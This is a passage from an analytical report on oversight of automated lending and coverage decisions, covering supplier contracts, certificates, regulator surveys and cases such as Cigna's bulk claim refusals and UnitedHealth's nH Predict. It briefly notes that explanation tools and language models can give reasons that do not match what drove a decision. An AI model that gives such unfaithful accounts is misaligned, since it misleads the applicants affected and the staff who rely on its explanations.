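For the reconstruction test, internal audit picks 60 closed decisions at random and gives them to staff who didn't work on them. A decision passes if the staff can reproduce the score from the stored inputs, confirm that the letter gave the reasons the lender had calculated, and find out who reviewed the file and what they saw. The lender has to define a pass beforehand, or "partly reconstructed" will soon count as one. If 51 of the 60 pass, the true pass rate is probably between 74% and 92%. Even if all 60 pass, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

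The remedy also depends on what is missing. The head of lending should deal with missing reviewers' reasons, while missing model versions probably require changing the supplier's contract.

Many boards get a maturity score instead, for which consultants or staff rate the firm from 1 to 5 on several aspects of its governance. Suppose that over a year our lender goes from 2 to 5 for policy and from 3 to 4 for training, stays at 3 for its inventory, and drops from 3 to 2 for both records and appeals. Its average rises from 2.8 to 3.2, mostly because it wrote a policy, even though it has become worse at explaining its decisions and correcting its mistakes.

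A firm starting from nothing can use a maturity scale to decide what to build first, and reviewers need a written policy that gives them authority to overrule the model. But the board has to look at some actual decisions to learn whether the policy is being followed.

Directors should also record what they do with the figures. The law firm Akerman gives a sample minute in which directors ask about a backlog in validating an underwriting model, request written answers within 30 days and schedule a follow-up. This would help them defend against a Caremark claim and make it more likely that someone clears the backlog.

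### Asking suppliers for proof

Our lender's staff couldn't reconstruct six of the sampled decisions because only the supplier knew which version of the model had run. Finspector, which sells AI for checking financial advertisements, argued in a response to the FSB that firms should expect evidence from their suppliers and write that requirement into contracts. It listed validation against the relevant rules, access to logs and audits, documented limitations, and defined points where a person can step in. The list is sensible, though Finspector presumably hopes to sell such evidence.

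Buyers usually begin with a questionnaire. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published one in 2021 for employers that buy hiring software, with 55 questions about how suppliers detect and reduce bias. Questionnaires help buyers compare suppliers and rule some out, but sales staff can answer many of the questions without consulting an engineer. A lender learns more by asking for something that the supplier must produce:

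| Common question | More useful request |
|---|---|
| Is your model explainable? | Give us the main reasons for these ten test applicants, and the comparison group you used |
| Do you keep logs? | Retrieve the full entry for a test request we sent three weeks ago |
| Do you tell customers about changes? | List last year's changes and the notice you gave for each |
| Have you tested for bias? | Send the results, including the groups you had too little data to test |
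| Does the system support human oversight? | Show us the screen our reviewers will see |

A supplier may answer the matching question honestly and still fail a request like this. For example, it might keep logs but delete them after 14 days.

### What to put in the contract

If the lender doesn't get these promises before it signs, the supplier has little reason to make them later. The main clauses might look like this:

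| Subject | The supplier's obligation |
|---|---|
| Logs | Record the exact model version, configuration and lender's decision number for every request, keep them for 25 months, and supply any entry within five working days |
| Changes | Give 30 days' notice and keep the old version available for 60 days after the switch; report urgent security fixes within a day |
| Explanations | Supply the main factors behind any output within five working days |
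| Audit | Let the lender, its auditor and its supervisor test the system and inspect records every year and after a serious failure |
| End of contract | Hand over all the lender's logs in a readable format |

The 25 months match Regulation B's record-keeping period. The five days leave the lender time to check the supplier's answer before its 30-day deadline for giving an applicant reasons. Keeping the old version available lets staff compare how both versions handle earlier applications, and use the model that made a recent decision to investigate a complaint about it.

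Some laws already require part of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires contracts for technology that supports critical functions to give the firm and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The EU's AI Act will require written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Our lender is usually only the deployer, so it would benefit indirectly, because its provider could get answers from the company behind the language model.

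The best starting point for explanations is probably the EU's model clauses for buying AI, which a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The high-risk version requires the supplier to help the buyer explain a particular outcome to the person affected, such as our applicant, including the key factors and which changes to the input would have changed the result. The clauses are voluntary, were written for public bodies, and leave issues like price and liability to the main contract, but a private lender could adapt them.

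Governments can set conditions for the AI vendors they buy from. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments that license proprietary systems to keep the right to access and test them. An April 2025 US memorandum directs federal agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor and to stop vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly available AI without consent.

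Our lender has less bargaining power than a government. Finspector notes that smaller firms also have less power than large banks to negotiate such rights, and a big AI company may offer them only its standard terms. Several small lenders could hire one auditor together, or buy through a software vendor large enough to negotiate. A lender that still can't get the model version for each request could choose not to use that model for refusals.

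### What a certificate proves

Suppliers often answer detailed questions by sending a certificate. For AI, the certificate is increasingly likely to be for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 on how an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses. The organisation must set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and keep improving how it manages AI. An annex lists 38 controls, including event logs and information for users, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. An outside auditor examines the documents and then how people apply them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks.

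A certificate from a reputable auditor is therefore good evidence that the supplier has a working system for managing AI. Our lender would need weeks to establish this itself. But the lender should also read the supplier's list of the controls it applies and the certificate's scope, which may cover only one product or office.

The certificate can't show why our applicant scored 520, whether the letter gave the true reasons, or whether the log entry still exists. The auditor examined a management system and only some of its records. If 5% of the supplier's log entries lack a model version and the auditor checks 20 at random, all 20 will be complete more than a third of the time. The auditor also didn't see how our lender uses the score.

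The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing let banks use certificates and audits shared with other customers, but tell them not to rely on these alone over time for critical functions. A certificate can reasonably replace many of a lender's questions about a supplier's policies, but the lender should still test whether the supplier can retrieve a log entry.

### Why suppliers refuse

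Suppliers have some good reasons to resist these demands. A competitor could use a scoring model's weights to copy it, and applicants who knew the weights could adjust their figures to get a better score. The lender can often manage without the weights, since an applicant needs the main factors and a validator can learn a lot by running test cases. If someone must see the weights, the contract can limit access to an independent auditor who must keep them secret. US law requires the lender to disclose the main factors, so a supplier that won't name them is withholding information the lender needs to comply.

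Security is a stronger objection to inspections. Logs may contain other customers' data, and details of the filters on a language model could help someone get around them. Inspections also take up the supplier's time. If 400 lenders each spent three days a year at the same supplier, its staff would host 1,200 days of visits, more than five people's full-time work. Shared audits make sense, provided each lender can still get the records of its own decisions.

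A privacy clause can also make a logging clause ineffective. Many business customers ask the supplier of a language model not to store their prompts or outputs, because these contain confidential data. If our lender made this request, it couldn't expect the supplier to produce the summary of application 4471 five months later, so it would need to keep its own copy.

Suppliers also don't know everything about how customers use their products. The scoring vendor can explain why the model estimated a 22% chance of default, but it may not know that the lender set the threshold at 580, filled a blank income field with an average or told reviewers to approve fewer loans. The company behind the language model may not even know that the model's summaries are used in loan decisions. Suppliers therefore can't fulfil a contract that makes them responsible for "explaining decisions". The contract should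 require the scoring vendor to explain the 22% estimate and leave the lender to explain why it refused the loan.

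## What audits, surveys and court cases show about practice

Few firms publish figures like those on our lender's board page, so outsiders have to judge practice from other evidence. Most of this evidence comes from firms' answers to questionnaires, the weakest kind. Regulators learn more when they read a firm's internal documents, and outside auditors can check some claims themselves. Courts can make both sides hand over evidence, but very few cases reach a ruling on the facts.

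### What British firms tell their regulators

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms how well they understood the AI they used, and 118 responded (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024). Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" and 34% a "complete understanding". The gaps arose mainly because firms used models built by other companies.

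In the same survey, 81% of the firms already using AI, or about 72 firms, applied some method of explaining it, and Shapley values were among the two most popular. Complete understanding of their AI was claimed by 34 firms, so at least half of those with an explanation method made no such claim. The two answers are compatible because a firm can calculate "debts −55, history −25" for a rented model without knowing how the supplier built it.

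Whether a firm has "complete understanding" of a model is also a matter of opinion. Boosted trees were the most common type of model, at 32% of all uses. A firm with careful engineers might well report "partial" understanding of them, while a less careful firm reports "complete".

84% of firms using AI had a person responsible for their AI framework. But firms could name several accountable parties for each use, and most named at least three. Executives were the most common choice (72%), followed by developers and data scientists (64%) and the business teams that used the AI (57%). If our lender named several parties in this way, the applicant still wouldn't know who could reverse the refusal.

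The regulators published a new edition of their survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and around half reported periodic reviews. These figures imply that more than 40 firms had policies, principles or standards but did not report ongoing monitoring.

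Other companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a *Financial Times* report, only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The 24% isn't comparable with the 46% and 34% from 2024, which covered all of a firm's AI.

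In the full survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes. However, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules. That group would arguably include an agent that refused every applicant who scored below 580, and the applicant would be no better off than if an autonomous agent had refused them.

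The survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) points out. Firms that are proud of their governance may be more likely to reply, and all respondents know that their regulators will read the answers. The results are therefore more likely to overstate good practice than to understate it. The regulators warn against comparing editions of the survey directly, because the respondents and the questions changed.

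### What the Australian regulator found in firms' files

For its report *Beware the gap* (REP 798, 2024), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) examined 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms, as they stood in December 2023. It also read the firms' policies and procedures, and met 12 of the firms to discuss its findings.

One lender used a model from a third-party platform to predict which applicants would default. About ten months after the model went live, an internal report to a senior committee said that the lender had built it with "limited understanding" of the platform, that critical parts of the documentation were missing, and that monitoring was poor. The report called the model a "black box with no ability to explain the variables in the scorecard". The lender kept using the model for several more months before switching to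 a simpler one.

For about a year, nobody at the lender could have truthfully told a refused applicant what had lowered their score. An American lender in that position couldn't have written a lawful notice for any refusal caused by the score. The score was only one input to each credit decision, and ASIC doesn't report how many people the lender refused.

Other firms had gaps in their records. When a supplier recalibrated one lender's credit scores, the lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that nobody had documented the effect of the change. Staff would have had no record to consult if an applicant had asked why their score fell that month. A better-run lender noticed unexpected scores in its weekly checks, traced the cause and looked for affected customers, but found none.

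ASIC also found that firms mean different things by human oversight. Most said that a "human in the loop" covered most of their models. Some meant that a person made each decision after seeing the model's output. Others meant that someone reviewed exceptions, helped to train the model or tested it from time to time. A survey that asked only whether firms had a human in the loop would not distinguish between these practices.

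Only 12 of the 23 firms had AI policies that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and only ten had policies that covered telling customers about AI. None appeared to have set up a specific way for customers to contest an AI-assisted decision. Some pointed to their ordinary complaints process, which is reasonable, but customers who don't know that AI was involved are unlikely to complain about it.

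Fourteen firms planned to use more AI. Thirteen were improving their governance at the same time or planning to, and only one seemed to have improved it beforehand. Two fairly small firms were already using AI that affected customers and had made no changes to their controls.

ASIC's review is better evidence than the British survey because firms had to produce documents, some of them damning. But ASIC did not test the outcomes of individual uses, so the review does not show how many customers got a wrong decision or a false reason. A sample of 23 firms is also too small to give reliable rates for the industry. The data are three years old, and generative AI then made up only 5% of the uses in operation.

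The follow-up began in August 2026, when ASIC made banks' use of AI in customer-facing services a focus of its plan for the year (Martin, 2026, *ASIC tightens AI watch, speeds up licensing*). iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts* adds that the review will concentrate on emerging uses. Britain's closest equivalent to REP 798 is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from supervision, talks with industry and the regulator's own testing schemes. These examples can guide firms, but they can't show how common each practice is.

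### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 allows outsiders to check employers directly. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job candidates or employees have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool and which characteristics it assesses.

The audit mainly compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark. It also doesn't require the employer to tell rejected candidates why the tool marked them down, so an employer could comply without explaining any decision.

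In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates for 13.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover them, because under the city's rules a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters read each application alongside the score can argue that none of these applies. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law. The 18 published audits may also be unrepresentative,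 because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or to say that the law doesn't cover it.

An audit by New York State's comptroller in December 2025 examined how New York City enforced the law. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

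The 17 cases are only potential ones, because a website doesn't prove which tools a company uses. But both teams looked at the same companies, so the difference between one and 17 must come mostly from how they looked. Two complaints are therefore very little evidence of how employers behave, especially if most callers never reach the right office.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected some claims. A system called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered each procedure necessary. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor to be refused. According to internal records seen by the reporters, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor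 told them that the work consisted of clicking and submitting, 50 claims at a time.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. The doctors had the training and formal authority to approve a claim, but they couldn't have opened the patients' files in the time they spent. The reporters described one patient, himself a doctor, who appealed after Cigna refused his claim for a $350 blood test as medically unnecessary. An outside reviewer eventually overturned the refusal.

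Cigna disputed the report. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it covered routine, low-cost tests and procedures, and that it sped up payment to doctors. It also said that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment, but a patient could still have to pay the bill. Cigna's point that PxDx was not AI is fair, and it makes the case more worrying for other firms, since a plain list was enough to reduce medical review to a click.

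Patients in California sued in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case but let other claims continue, partly because the health plans had promised that a medical director would decide what care was necessary. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would break the law. No finding on how the doctors worked seems to have followed by late 2026, so the 1.2-second figure still rests on journalists' reporting from company records.

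### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has a subsidiary called naviHealth that used a model, nH Predict, to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used the estimates to cut off care that the patients' doctors considered necessary.

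One of the patients was Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022, at 91. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year. The news site STAT had reported that managers told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the model predicted. If that is right, an employee could formally disagree with the model but had less than five hours of leeway on a predicted stay of 20 days.

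UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and carers what help a patient may need. The company said it bases coverage decisions on the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

The 90% error rate that the complaint attributes to the model, often repeated in news reports, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be far below 90%, but it could still be high enough to have harmed thousands of people who never appealed.

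A US Senate subcommittee obtained better figures from UnitedHealth and reported in October 2024 that the company's denial rate for this kind of care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The figures are solid evidence that the rate doubled, but they don't establish that nH Predict caused the rise or that the additional denials were wrong.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims concern the company's promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence, and there seems to have been no judgment on the merits by late 2026. Internal messages and records of who overrode the model could settle the dispute about its role, if the company kept them.

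### The Houston teachers' scores

An older public-sector case got further. Houston's school district rated teachers partly with a statistical model, from the software company SAS, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over poor scores. Each teacher received a score and could challenge a dismissal, so the district formally provided both a reason and a review. The teachers' union sued in 2014.

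SAS treated its method as a trade secret and shared it with neither the teachers nor the district. During the case, the teachers' expert got limited access to the software but couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had told teachers that it wouldn't correct an individual score, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

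The district argued that the teachers had no right to a private company's secrets. In May 2017 a federal judge partly agreed, reasoning that SAS could keep its secrets but that a public body might have to stop using scores to dismiss people if it couldn't let them check those scores. The judge sent this claim to trial and rejected the teachers' other claims. The two sides settled that October. The district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them.

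Because the case settled, no trial court ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. But the earlier ruling rested largely on undisputed facts, so it is firmer than anything yet decided about Cigna or UnitedHealth. It concerned a public employer bound by the constitutional right to due process, so a refused applicant couldn't use it against our lender.

### The failures by cause

| Cause | Clearest example | Status |
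|---|---|---|
| No explanation produced | The Australian lender's black-box credit model | Admitted in the lender's own internal report |
| Unfaithful explanation | None | Nobody tested for it |
| Reviewer without time | Cigna's bulk refusals | Reported from internal records; Cigna disputes the account |
| Reviewer without real authority | UnitedHealth's staff and the 1% target | Reported and alleged; UnitedHealth denies that the model decides |
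| Missing record | The undocumented recalibration in Australia | Admitted in the lender's own notes |
| Supplier who won't disclose | SAS and the Houston scores | Largely undisputed in court |

The examples are too few to show which cause is most common, and they are skewed by who happened to leak, sue or reply. Hurried reviewers are probably over-represented, because computers record review times automatically and a figure like 1.2 seconds attracts press coverage. The Uber ruling in Amsterdam is the closest thing to a court finding on this.

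Secretive suppliers are probably more common than one old court case suggests. In the 2026 British survey, 34% of firms said limited transparency into outside AI systems constrained their use. One Australian firm told ASIC that vendors were reluctant to provide much beyond marketing literature, and it couldn't identify the technique behind every one of its models. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey that found significant, unresolved friction between financial firms and vendors over accountability, although regulators hold the firms responsible.

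One row is empty because none of these surveys, reviews, audits or lawsuits compared the reasons people received with what had driven the decisions. The British regulators asked whether firms used explanation methods, but not whether anyone had checked the results. New York's bias audits don't cover individual reasons. The lack of examples is therefore not evidence that false reasons are rare, and experiments show that explanation software and language models can both give them.

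An American bank examiner could check without much difficulty whether the reasons given in refusal letters are true. The examiner could take 200 letters, replace the applicant's values for the factors named in each one with those of a typical approved borrower, and rerun the stored application through the same version of the model. If the score hardly moved in 40 cases, the lender would need to explain those letters. This would work only where the lender had kept the inputs and the model, and where the supplier allowed the test, so a false reason is hardest to catch at a firm that also has one of the last two problems in the table.
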